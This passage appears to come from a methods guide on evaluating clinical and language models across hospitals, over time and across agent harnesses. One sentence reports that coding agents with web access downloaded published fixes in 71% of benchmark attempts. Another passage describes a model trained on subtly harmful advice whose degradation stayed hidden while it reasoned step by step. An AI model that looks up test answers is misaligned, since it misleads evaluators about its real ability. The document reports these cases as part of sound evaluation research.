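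In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the model on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems, all of which had trained it locally.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that caught 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
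| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |
| Median stay, in days | 0.9 | 1.25 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The original model, running silently on the same patients, had AUCs between 0.65 and 0.84, and the revised model performed better at every site. This comparison is better evidence of progress than one with the 0.63 from 2021, which was calculated with a different definition of sepsis.

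A hospital should not copy its neighbour's threshold, because the same threshold can catch a different share of cases at another site. A threshold of 25, which Epic suggested as a starting point for evaluation, would have caught fewer than 60% of cases at Michigan and more than 60% at Emory.

Epic advises against using scores from a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that time. Counting those patients as missed lowers the share of Michigan's sepsis cases that the model caught at the chosen threshold from 60% to about 42%, though no model could have given much warning of sepsis that developed so early.

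Differences in the mix of patients probably explain part of the range in AUC. At Mass General Brigham, the AUC was 0.89 overall but only 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. Two thirds of visits there ended with the patient going home from the emergency department, and hardly any of these patients had sepsis. Such patients are easy to rank below sick ones, so including them raises the AUC. The short median stays at Emory and MetroHealth suggest that those hospitals also had many such patients.

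The definition of sepsis still affects the measured performance. Dutta and colleagues scored the same predictions against three official definitions and got AUCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94. They also repeated the test for label leakage. The AUC for Sepsis-3 did not fall when they used only predictions made before the first blood culture or intravenous antibiotics. It fell to 0.75 when they used only predictions made before the first order for lactate, a blood test that doctors often use when they suspect sepsis. They concluded that the model still performed well before doctors recognised sepsis. That conclusion is too generous given the lactate result, although the revised model seems to depend less on doctors' suspicions than the original did.

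Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, ran the revised model at the three Tufts Medicine hospitals without local training, so this was a true external validation. They evaluated it in two ways. The usual method uses each patient's highest score, taken from the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis and from the whole stay for everyone else. It gave an AUC of 0.86 and six false alerts for each true one. The other method tests every hour how well the recent scores predict sepsis in the next eight hours. It gave an average AUC of 0.62 and 24 false alerts for each true one.

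Hospitals often mute repeated alerts for some hours so that staff are interrupted less. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated this, the AUC fell to 0.53, hardly better than guessing, probably because early false alarms triggered the muting and blocked later, correct alerts.

The per-patient figure suits a hospital that puts each flagged patient on a watch list once, while the hourly figure is more useful to a nurse who has to answer every alert. Other studies found higher AUCs for individual predictions, such as 0.84 at Mass General Brigham. Those hospitals had trained the model locally, but the evaluation method probably matters too. The Tufts researchers compared patients at the same hour of their stay, so the fact that most sepsis occurs soon after arrival did not raise the model's score.

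### Models that held up elsewhere

Some models work almost as well at a new site as at the original one. Delirium is a sudden state of confusion that is common in older hospital patients and that staff often miss. *Machine Learning Multimodal Model for Delirium Risk Stratification* (2025) describes a model that predicts delirium from hospital records and clinicians' notes, and reports that four times as many cases were detected once the model was in use. A follow-up study in *JAMA Network Open* moved the model from Mount Sinai Hospital to Mount Sinai Morningside and ran it live without retraining. Yesil (2026), in *AI Delirium Model Survives External Hospital Testing*, reports that its AUC was 0.94 at the first hospital and 0.91 at the second, where patients were older and differed in ethnicity, diagnosis and rates of dementia.

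At the second hospital, 26% of flagged patients had delirium, compared with 19% at the first. An evaluator who looked only at the AUC would have expected a lower share at the second hospital. About three in four alerts there were still false.

Yesil takes the result as proof that models using clinical text can keep their accuracy at separate hospitals without retraining. One move between hospitals is not enough to prove this, and both belong to the same health system, so their staff may keep records in similar ways. A test at a hospital in another country would be stronger. *Retrospective external validation of the Mayo Delirium Prediction tool* reports such a test, in which the tool kept its accuracy among consecutive patients in Switzerland despite differences in population and diagnostic methods.

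These successes do not show how often models perform well at new sites. *Prediction Models for In-Hospital Delirium Using Routinely Collected Electronic Health Record Data* (2026) reviewed 29 studies and found that only a minority had tested a model on new patients as they arrived, and that more complex models did not consistently perform better at new sites. *AI Models Fail External Hypothermia Validation* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of models that predict dangerous cooling during surgery. Their pooled C-index (here equivalent to the AUC) was 0.84 in internal tests and 0.76 in external ones. Yesil attributes the drop to overfitting, meaning that the models had learned quirks of the data used to develop them. That is plausible, but a different mix of patients could also lower the C-index.

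### Dividing a drop into its causes

In this invented example, a tool looks for fractures in X-ray images. Sharp images are easy and blurred ones are hard.

| | Site A | Site B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of easy cases | 80% | 50% |
| Accuracy on easy cases | 95% | 90% |
| Accuracy on hard cases | 70% | 60% |
| Overall accuracy | 90% | 75% |

To find out how much of the 15-point drop comes from the change in case mix, the evaluator reweights site A's results to match site B's mix:

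(0.5 × 95%) + (0.5 × 70%) = 82.5%

The larger share of hard cases explains 7.5 points of the drop, from 90% to 82.5%. The other 7.5 points, from 82.5% to 75%, come from lower accuracy on the same kinds of case, which suggests that the relation between images and correct answers has changed. For instance, doctors at site B might count hairline cracks as fractures while those at site A do not.

The split depends on the order of the calculation. If the evaluator instead keeps site A's case mix and applies site B's accuracies, the result is 84%, so the change in the relation explains 6 points of the drop and the change in case mix explains 9. Both splits are valid, but evaluators should choose the order in advance and report it.

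The estimates for the parts of the drop are also less certain than the estimate for the total. With 1,000 cases from site A and 400 from site B, the 95% interval for the 7.5 points due to the relation would run from about 2 to 13 points.

Cai and colleagues avoid having to choose either site's mix by comparing the sites on a shared one. Let R_A(x) be the model's average error at site A on cases with inputs x, and R_B(x) the same at site B. E_A, E_B and E_S stand for averages over the cases at site A, the cases at site B and the shared mix. Then

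error at B − error at A =

E_S[R_A(X)] − E_A[R_A(X)] (more of the hard cases that site A also has)

\+ E_S[R_B(X) − R_A(X)] (a change in the relation)

\+ E_B[R_B(X)] − E_S[R_B(X)] (cases that are rare or absent at site A)

The shared mix gives the most weight to cases that are common at both sites. If an input x has frequency p(x) at site A and q(x) at site B, its frequency in the shared mix is proportional to p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)). In the X-ray example, this gives 68% easy cases and 32% hard ones. The three parts of the drop are then 2.9, 6.6 and 5.5 points, which again add up to 15. Cai and colleagues warn that the division between the two parts due to case mix, the first and third, can be somewhat arbitrary, so it is often sensible to add them together, which gives 8.4 points here.

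Real cases have too many inputs to sort into two kinds, so the evaluator can instead train a second model to predict which site each case came from. With equal numbers of cases from each site, the evaluator weights each case by the predicted probability that it came from the other site. Cases that the second model confidently assigns to their own site get weights close to zero.

This weighting is necessary because the sites can be compared only on the kinds of patients they both treat. Suppose site A treats only adults, while a fifth of the new site's patients are children. The tool is correct for 90% of adults at site A, and for 85% of adults and 50% of children at the new site, so its overall accuracy there is 78%. Seven points of the 12-point drop come from the children. Reweighting site A's adults cannot show whether the tool would have done better with children at site A.

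### Choosing a remedy

Each cause of a drop calls for a different response. Cai and colleagues illustrate this with an employment model they trained in West Virginia and tested in Maryland.

| Main cause of the drop | What to do | In the employment example |
|---|---|---|
| More hard cases of a familiar kind | Retrain on the existing data, with more weight on those cases | Reweight West Virginia's residents to resemble Maryland's |
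| A change in the relation | Label new cases at the new site, or add inputs that explain the difference | Survey Maryland, or record more about each person |
| Cases rare or absent at the first site | Collect those cases and retrain | Survey the groups in Maryland that are uncommon in West Virginia |

Before paying for new data, the evaluator should check for simpler explanations. If two hospitals define sepsis differently, or one records a blood test in the wrong unit, the calculation will usually show a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, even if their patients are identical. The same happens if the cases differ in some way that nobody recorded. For example, among X-rays recorded as blurred, site B's may be blurrier than site A's, and better imaging equipment might then help more than a new model.

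### Does accuracy at home predict accuracy elsewhere?

Buyers comparing several models often have only the developers' own figures. Those figures would be more useful if the model that performed best in the developers' tests also performed best at other sites.

WILDS, a 2021 collection of ten datasets, lets researchers study this using naturally occurring shifts, such as wildlife photographs from new cameras and tissue slides from new hospitals. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller and colleagues compared many models on several datasets, including some from WILDS. On most of them, a plot of accuracy in the original setting against accuracy in the new one was close to a straight line once they had rescaled both axes. Models that were more accurate in the original setting were therefore also more accurate in the new one, although accuracy usually fell between the two. The pattern was much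 weaker for the tissue slides.

Later studies found more exceptions. Teney and colleagues (2023) showed that the relationship is sometimes reversed on real data, so that the best model at home is a worse choice for the new site. *WhyShift* (2023), by Liu, Namkoong and colleagues, studied tabular data such as census records. The most common shifts there were changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes, and accuracy at home was a less reliable guide where these changes were large. *TableShift* (2023), another collection of tabular data, did show a linear trend.

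Dividing a drop into its causes helps explain the disagreement. If only the case mix changes, a model that does better on every kind of case will do better in any mix. If the relation changes, the model that learned the old relation most closely may lose the most. Suppose one hospital uses its portable X-ray machine only for very sick patients. A model that recognises that machine's images will do well there, but badly at a hospital that uses a portable machine for everyone.

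Even when models rank the same at every site, their accuracy can vary widely between sites. The revised sepsis model beat the original at all four health systems that Wong, Currey and colleagues studied, so a hospital could reasonably have guessed which of the two to try, but not whether 13% or 26% of flagged patients would have sepsis.

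## Measuring change over time

A model that passes its test at a new site can still do worse there two years later, either because conditions have changed or because the model itself has changed while keeping the same name. A hospital that runs its own frozen model has only the first problem, but a company that uses a hosted model, which runs on the provider's computers, can have both.

An evaluator can tell whether a change in results comes from the model or from the cases by testing both versions of the model on both old and new cases. Suppose a company uses a hosted model to sort customers' emails, and staff have recorded the correct category for each email.

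| | 500 emails from 2025 | 500 emails from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 version of the model | 84% | 79% |
| 2026 version of the model | 81% | 80% |

Accuracy fell from 84% last year to 80% this year, after a new version replaced the old one. The old version gets only 79% of this year's emails right, so going back to it would not help. Either the emails have become harder to sort or the right way to sort them has changed. A manager who compared only the two yearly results might blame the new version.

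### Splitting a test by date

To estimate how a model's performance will change over time, a developer can train it on cases from before a certain date and test it on later ones. A random split puts cases from every month into both the training and test sets, so the test contains no period that is new to the model. If outcomes take 90 days to appear, the training cases should stop at least 90 days before the test period starts. Otherwise the model learns from outcomes that nobody would have known when the test period began.

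*A machine learning framework for predicting healthcare insurance claim denials* split its data by date. Its main measure was the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises the positive predictive value across thresholds. This area was 0.881 over the first month of the test and 0.777 over the full twelve months. Insurers denied 45% of claims in the first month and 33% over the full twelve months, and a lower denial rate reduces this measure even if the model is as good as before. The ordinary AUC, which does not depend on the denial rate, fell by only 0.035.

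Splitting data by date does not show how a model would perform at a new site. In the insurance test, 95% of the later claims came from medical providers that were also in the training data. When the researchers instead withheld all claims from 24 of the 123 providers, the score was 0.677.

A rolling test moves forward through the data one period at a time. The evaluator can keep the model frozen, to see how quickly its performance declines, or retrain it at each step, to see how much retraining would help. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* did both using past hospital records. The frozen model's AUC fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024, and its daily error in predicting the number of beds needed rose from 2.7 to 10.6. With weekly retraining, the AUC in 2024 was 0.838 and the error was 1.8 beds. Monthly retraining did almost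 as well as weekly over the whole period, so a hospital could retrain less often.

### Tables of training period against test period

A fuller version of the rolling test trains one model on each period and tests every model on every period. The *dashi* library automates this and can train each model on a single period or on all the data up to a given date. The AUCs below are invented.

| | Tested on 2023 | Tested on 2024 | Tested on 2025 |
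|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 2023 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Trained on 2024 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Trained on 2025 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.85 |

The model trained on 2025 data does as well on that year as the older models did on theirs, so something changed between 2024 and 2025 that retraining fixes. If all three models had scored about 0.76 on 2025, that would mean the year's cases were harder to predict, and retraining would achieve little. Only the cells above the diagonal resemble actual use, because a model in use has to predict cases that come after its training data.

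Fernández-Narro and colleagues made such a table from notes on 2.6 million emergency calls in the Valencia region of Spain between 2014 and 2025. The models predicted from the notes whether a life was at risk. Those trained only on notes from 2014 did worst, because the service changed its protocols and how it stored information at the end of that year. The notes also changed noticeably in March 2020, yet every model did unusually well on notes from 2020. The researchers think that lockdown reduced the variety of emergencies, which made the remaining ones easier to classify.

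Training on newer data does not always improve a model. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* trained a separate model on each year of data from 2008 to 2017 and tested them all on patients from 2018 in Hong Kong. The AUC for predicting death was 0.852 with the 2008 data, 0.881 with the 2013 data and 0.878 with the 2017 data. The difference between the 2013 and 2017 models is too small to justify choosing the older one, but the results suggest that a hospital there would have gained little by retraining every year.

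### Drift in the inputs

Outcomes can take months to arrive, so evaluators often measure drift in the inputs instead. One common measure is the Jensen–Shannon distance. If P and Q are the frequencies of each kind of input in two periods, and M is their average, then

distance = √[½ D(P, M) + ½ D(Q, M)], where D(P, M) = Σ P(x) × log₂[P(x) / M(x)]

The distance is 0 if the two periods have identical inputs and 1 if they have none in common. The form-reader in the first section handles typed forms better than handwritten ones. If the share of typed forms falls from 90% to 50%, the distance is 0.38 and accuracy drops by 10 points. If the software read both kinds equally well, the distance would still be 0.38 but accuracy would not change.

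Conversely, the distance can be zero even when the correct answers have changed, because it measures only inputs. In the earlier library example, people ask the same question before and after the opening hours change, but the correct answer is different.

*A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a case of harmless drift at Clalit, an Israeli health organisation whose model predicts which patients with chronic illnesses will need hospital care. Clalit noticed a shift in the recorded values of one blood test, LDH, and its staff reran the model on past data with and without a correction for the shift. LDH was only one of 48 inputs and not an important one. The same shift in a more important input could have affected the predictions, according to the paper.

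Some newer methods try to detect only harmful drift. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) describes one for a type of model that makes predictions from tables of data. The method briefly retrains part of the model to contradict its own predictions on the new cases while staying correct on a few labelled old ones. These goals conflict if the new cases resemble the old ones, but the model can meet both more easily if the new cases are very different, and the method then raises an alarm. On 14 datasets, it matched or beat 15 other methods at detecting harmful shifts and gave fewer false alarms on harmless shifts than most of them. However, its mathematical proof covers only extreme shifts. An evaluator should still label a sample of new cases before concluding that a model has got worse.

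### A risk score for US veterans

The US Veterans Health Administration uses a score called Care Assessment Needs to estimate which patients will go into hospital or die within 90 days. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) followed one version of it in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, using the records of 7.2 million veterans. The health service trained this version on data from 2016 and introduced it in January 2019. The researchers recalculated the scores for each December from 2016 to 2020, keeping the original formula unchanged.

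| | December 2016 | December 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who went into hospital or died within 90 days | 3.8% | 3.0% |
| Average predicted risk | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| Share of these patients that the score flagged | 48.4% | 48.0% |
| Flagged patients who went into hospital or died | 18.3% | 14.3% |

Performance hardly changed before the pandemic. By the end, the score was wrongly flagging an estimated 18,288 more patients than at the start, while its AUC had stayed stable.

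The share of flagged patients who went into hospital or died fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, almost entirely because these outcomes became rarer. The score flags the top tenth of patients regardless of how many are at risk. If it had still caught 48.4% of cases in 2020, about 14.4% of flagged patients would have gone into hospital or died, close to the actual 14.3%.

Kolla and colleagues also name changed inputs as a cause of the drift. Nineteen inputs had shifted, many of them related to the use of telehealth and hospital visits. But when the team retrained the model without the inputs it suspected, the drift was as large as before.

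The average predicted risk is more informative. It was 3.7% in both years, while the true rate fell to 3.0%, so by 2020 the model overestimated risk by about a quarter. Patients with similar records had become less likely to go into hospital, perhaps because many people avoided hospitals during the pandemic. Recalibrating the model would correct the predicted risks but leave the same tenth of patients flagged. The health service would have to flag fewer people to reduce the number of false alarms.

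The study used one score per patient per year, so it could not detect changes within a year. It also ended in early 2021, and the outcomes may have become more common again once hospitals returned to normal.

### Calibration often changes first

Other studies found that a model's ranking of cases held up better than its probabilities. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems at a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models or their thresholds. One system predicted which patients would need intensive care. Its AUC was 0.82 before introduction, 0.81 in the first six months and 0.78 after that. Over the same periods, its calibration slope fell from 1.01 to 0.88 and then to 0.71. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower one means the model's high predictions are too high and its low ones too low.

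The falls in calibration were more strongly associated with missing and late inputs, such as laboratory results that had not arrived, than with changes in the patients. Some of the early fall may therefore come from the move to live data rather than the passage of time. Kopanitsa does not name the systems, so other researchers cannot easily check the results.

Drift can fluctuate instead of getting steadily worse. *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys* tested a score frozen in 2015. The AUC stayed between 0.85 and 0.86 until 2023. Suicide attempts were 83% of the predicted number in 2017, 92% in 2019, 102% in 2021 and 90% in 2023. An evaluator who tested the score only in 2015 and 2021 would have concluded that its calibration was stable.

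For some uses, calibration matters far more than ranking. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* applied a model built on data from 2016 and 2017 to six years of emergency visits. The AUC rose from 0.860 on the original data to an average of 0.875, but the daily error in the predicted number of beds rose from 0.04 to 7.4. The first error was small partly because the researchers measured it on the data they had used to build the model. Even so, a manager who looked only at the AUC would have thought the model was improving.

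### Names and snapshots

With a hosted model, the evaluator must also check that the model has stayed the same. Software calls such a model by name through an API. Some names refer to a snapshot, a fixed, dated version. Others are aliases, which the provider can point to a newer version at any time. For example, the name "deepseek-chat" referred to ten successive releases over 19 months.

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) scored nine AI companies on what they disclose about changes to their models. All nine offer dated or numbered versions, but only five document a version that customers can pin their software to, and only two publish a list of which snapshot each alias currently uses. Seven publish numerical safety results. None of the nine gives outsiders a way to verify that the model answering their requests is the one the company evaluated.

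OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5, for instance, gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" but does not match these names to the snapshots customers use, which have names like "gpt-5-2025-08-07". Anthropic came closest to meeting the standard because it names the snapshot it tested, but customers still have to trust that they are getting that snapshot. Independent testing is difficult too, since six of the nine companies have terms that restrict benchmarking or could be read as restricting it.

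One person did the scoring, though the second author checked the evidence. The scorecard measures disclosure, so it cannot show how often the companies change their models. It does show that better disclosure is possible. Replicate, a hosting company, labels each model version with a code calculated from its contents, so a different version gets a different code.

Evaluators should use a snapshot where they can, and record its name, the date and all settings with every result. They should also save the replies, because providers eventually retire old snapshots. Even with a snapshot, the provider may still change its filters or the way it serves the model.

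### ChatGPT in 2023

Public concern about changing models grew in 2023, when Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found large differences on several tasks. For example, the share of GPT-4's programs that ran directly fell from 52% to 10%. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, cite this drop as happening without a version change, but Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, point out that the study openly compared different versions.

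Many people took the study as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that a change in behaviour is not necessarily a loss of capability. The June version had started adding formatting marks around its code, and the test counted these replies as failures without checking whether the code was correct.

This criticism is right about capability, but the change still mattered to anyone whose software ran the replies automatically. An evaluator can address both concerns by scoring each reply twice, once on whether it follows the required format and once on whether the content is correct after the formatting is removed.

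### Fixed cases and a paired test

A regression set is a fixed collection of cases that an evaluator runs on every new version of a system. Chishti and colleagues suggest grouping the cases by the harm a failure would cause and setting a pass mark for each group. A company that generates database code might require that over 95% of programs pass their tests, that every reply has the right format and that no reply contains a security fault.

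In a small trial with 25 prompts and seven Claude models, code for databases and logins stayed stable, while tasks with structured output changed more. Checking a requirement of 100% takes many more cases than this, because by the rule of three (see the section on test cases), 50 correct replies out of 50 are still compatible with a failure rate of about 6%.

Using the same cases for both versions makes the comparison more sensitive, as in the earlier test with fluent and learners' English. In the invented example, the old version sorted 420 of the 500 emails from 2025 correctly (84%), and the new one sorted 405 correctly (81%).

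| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 395 | 25 |
| Old version wrong | 10 | 70 |

McNemar's test uses only the 35 emails that one version got right and the other got wrong. If the versions were equally good, each of these emails would be equally likely to favour either one. The test statistic is

z = (25 − 10) / √(25 + 10) = 2.54

which gives a p-value of about 0.01. An evaluator who treated the two runs as separate samples would instead calculate

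z = (0.84 − 0.81) / √(2 × 0.825 × 0.175 / 500) = 1.25

with a p-value of about 0.21, and would miss the change.

The 95% interval for the loss in the paired comparison is about 0.7 to 5.3 points. The new version therefore does worse on these emails, but if the company had decided in advance to accept a loss of up to 2 points, it would not know whether the loss is acceptable. It would also want to test the new version on this year's emails, where the new version did slightly better than the old one.

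Test cases can leak or go out of date. The evaluator should keep them private, check regularly that their answers are still correct, and add recent cases as a separate group so that results on the original cases can still be compared over time.

### How often a model disagrees with itself

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same version can be right about an email on Monday and wrong about it on Tuesday. Running the old version twice shows how much its answers vary by chance. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls this a null test because the true difference between the runs is zero. He notes that the 2023 study of ChatGPT reported self-disagreement rates of 2.8% and 7.0%.

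In the email example, 35 of 500 results (7%) changed between versions. Suppose 35 results also change when the company runs the old version twice, with 17 newly wrong and 18 newly right. Then the number of changes between versions is not evidence of a new model, but their direction is, since 25 of the 35 were for the worse. Running each email several times and averaging the results would reduce the noise.

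Chishti and colleagues might have interpreted one of their results differently if they had done this. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a database program that passed all its tests one day, but its program for the same task failed one test the next day. They suggest that the provider had silently changed its infrastructure. But they also found that the same prompt sometimes led to a pass in one run and a failure in another, so chance is at least as likely an explanation.

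The evaluator also has to keep the marking constant. If a language model marks the replies, the same version of it should mark the old and new replies together. Kaplan argues that the model's biases then largely cancel out.

A fixed test set can still miss a change if the evaluator runs it under only one setting. Kaplan retrained a small model on medical advice, varying how much of it was subtly harmful. When the model reasoned step by step, its behaviour looked no worse than after training on correct advice until about 90% of the advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, its behaviour got steadily worse as the share of harmful advice rose.

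### Detecting undisclosed changes

Running hundreds of cases every day is expensive, so Chauvin and colleagues developed a cheaper check. Before a language model produces each token (a word or part of a word), it calculates a probability for every possible token. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest few. The researchers send the single letter "x", ask for one token and record these log probabilities. The values vary slightly between requests, so the researchers average them over several requests from each period and test whether the averages differ by more than chance would explain.

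In laboratory tests on five models, the method could detect a single step of additional training. Hourly checks of one model would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 or more for the two other methods tested.

The team then checked 189 endpoints, each a particular model at a particular provider, every hour for more than four months. They compared each day's results with the previous day's and reported a change only when the difference was large and far outside the endpoint's normal variation. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints. Thirty-four of the changes affected open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same because anyone can download the weights.

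Judging by the providers, about 150 of the 189 endpoints served open-weight models, so around 30 of the 37 changes would have involved them if all endpoints had changed equally often. The study is good evidence that hosts of open-weight models make undisclosed changes, but weaker evidence that they do so more often than companies serving their own models.

The method also cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware or software, and nobody has confirmed the 37 changes. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of those two said it makes changes regularly. At least one of the 37 was probably superficial, since only the text of the tokens changed and the probabilities stayed the same. A suspected change is therefore a reason to rerun the regression set, which will show whether the change matters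 for the user's work.

Only 23% of the endpoints the team could reach through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, returned log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) addresses the same problem for users who see only the answers. *Forty Questions* (2026) describes another method, which asks for one-word answers, such as the name of a colour or a fruit. With forty answers, the method correctly identified the model from among 94 candidates 92.5% of the time. This should work well for detecting that a provider has substituted a different model, but a small update might leave all forty answers the same.

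### A GPT-4o result that disappeared

An experiment in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (Liu, 2026) illustrates how hard it can be to find the cause of a change. A program chose among 11 styles of answering, such as working step by step or using analogies. GPT-4o compared each answer with a standard one, and the program used the winning styles more often. Liu measured how much the habits the program learned on text tasks affected its later choices on visual tasks, with zero meaning no effect.

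In May the effect averaged 1.18 over eight runs. In June Liu repeated the experiment with the same procedure and named snapshot, and the effect was exactly zero in all eight runs. Liu concludes that an unannounced update to GPT-4o is the only plausible explanation.

There are at least two other possible explanations. The first is that api2d, the intermediary through which Liu reached GPT-4o, may have passed the requests to a different model. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, tested 24 endpoints from three unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, and 11 failed a check of the model's identity. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through the official API and about 37% through the resellers. These results make it a serious possibility that api2d substituted a model, though they do not show that it did.

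The June runs may also have failed for a technical reason. The program chose its styles partly at random, so even if the judge's preferences had changed, eight results of exactly zero would be unlikely. If the program had stopped receiving GPT-4o's verdicts or reading them correctly, it might never have updated how it chose styles, which would produce exactly this result.

A later test is also evidence against a lasting update. On 27 June, Liu ran the experiment with the same snapshot through another service, DMXAPI, and the effect returned, at 1.25 in five runs. The paper calls a test through DMXAPI an official replication in one place, but says elsewhere that nobody attempted an official replication. Chauvin and colleagues also saw no change in this snapshot between June and December 2025, although that was before Liu's experiment.

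The case shows that a result from a hosted model can disappear within weeks, but it is weak evidence that OpenAI changed the model. In June, Liu could have narrowed down the cause by checking which model api2d was using and repeating the runs through OpenAI's own API on the same day.

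## Testing the model together with its software and settings

A fixed snapshot protects an evaluator from undisclosed changes to the model, but the parts around the model can also change its results.

| Part of the system | How it can alter results |
|---|---|
| System prompt | An instruction to keep replies short can also cut out useful reasoning |
| Reasoning effort | Less reasoning is faster and cheaper but can lead to more mistakes |
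| Tools | A calculator prevents slips in arithmetic, while web access may let the model look up the answers to a test |
| Memory | In a long conversation, the harness may shorten or drop something the model still needs |
| Hardware and number format | A tiny rounding difference can change one word, and then everything after it |
| Time and computing limits | The computer may stop a program before it finishes |

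Some of these effects are large. When Liu and Han (2026, *What Does a Harness Buy?*) first ran coding agents with web access, the DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix in 71% of attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and removed web access.

Rounding matters because a model's next word depends on all the earlier ones. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) ran small models on different hardware set-ups. The standard deviation of one model's accuracy between set-ups was 8.4 percentage points on 30 competition problems and 1.4 points on a set of 500 problems.

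*HEPTABench* (2026), a framework for testing agents on particle physics, adds the provider to the list because companies hosting the same model may use different system instructions or handle long conversations differently.

### Interaction effects

An interaction effect occurs when the effect of one factor, such as the harness, depends on another, such as the model. In this invented example, two models each run in two harnesses.

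| | Harness A | Harness B | Change from A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 70 | 78 | +8 |
| Model 2 | 72 | 69 | −3 |

interaction = 8 − (−3) = 11 points

Model 2 leads by 2 points in harness A, and model 1 leads by 9 in harness B. Scores are 2.5 points higher on average in harness B, but neither model improves by that amount. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a test of agents on medical tasks, calculates the share of the variation in scores that comes from the harness or its interaction with the model. For these scores, that share is 75%, even though the harnesses differ little on average.

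If each score comes from a separate set of 500 tasks, the 95% interval for the interaction runs from about 3 to 19 points. The reversal in ranking is less certain, because model 2's true result in harness A could be from 4 points behind model 1 to 8 points ahead. Estimating an interaction also takes four times as many tasks as estimating the average difference between the models to the same precision.

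Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, ran several models in four harnesses and found a much larger interaction between model and harness. On 45 software repair tasks, each attempted four times, DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview scored 36% and MiniMax M3 scored 31% in OpenAI's Codex CLI. In OpenCode, an open-source harness, DeepSeek scored 32% and MiniMax scored 63%. With so few tasks, DeepSeek's lead in Codex CLI could be due to chance, but MiniMax's much larger lead in OpenCode probably isn't.

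The study also shows that a system can finish its work without doing it well. On a set of simulated multi-day tasks, Kimi K2.7 ended every attempt normally in Codex CLI but scored 12 out of 100. In OpenCode it ended 88% of attempts normally and scored 70, so an evaluator who checked only for crashes would have chosen the harness with the lower score.

### Separating harness effects from chance

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus found in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that agents' scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points between single runs of the same system.

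Liu and Han therefore compared changes of harness with reruns of the same system. They ran seven models in three harnesses: Claude Code, OpenCode and the much simpler mini-SWE-agent. On the 45 hardest SWE-bench tasks, changing the harness typically changed whether the system passed or failed on 13% of tasks. Rerunning the same system also changed the result on 13%, and changing the model changed it on 26%. No harness was best for every model.

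Some pairings did show a real effect. On 445 other tasks, Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses. OpenCode does not prompt a model to continue when a reply hits the length limit. This ended 34 attempts, 33 of which failed. On the 73 tasks where the limit had ended an attempt, passes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 with a higher limit, though this gain could be chance (p = 0.076). DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, by contrast, scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent on the hardest tasks. The choice of harness also changed one model's cost by a factor of three to four.

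Other studies also found that the model usually matters more than the harness. In *InfoOrgBench* (2026), a test of organising scattered information, changing the harness moved the scores of seven of nine models by at most 2.3 points. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which covers many benchmarks, found that the range of model effects was 5.2 times the range of harness effects. But that analysis estimates a single average effect for each harness, so a harness that raised one model's score and lowered another's by the same amount would appear to have no effect.

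The interaction between a model and its harness can affect safety as well as skill. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested whether four models followed banking rules. One was the most compliant, at 93.6%, when the harness included a reviewer, and the least compliant, at 82.1%, when the model had to search for the rules. The overall evidence for an interaction was only suggestive (p = 0.07).

Most changes between well-built harnesses probably make little difference to accuracy, but nobody can tell in advance which pairings of model and harness are the exceptions. A buyer should test the exact pairing it plans to use and run the test at least twice.

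### Choosing which combinations to test

A factorial design tests every combination of the chosen factors. Two models, two harnesses and two levels of reasoning effort make eight combinations. With 100 cases for each combination, the evaluator can estimate the average effect of each factor by comparing 400 cases with the other 400, and can also check whether the factors interact.

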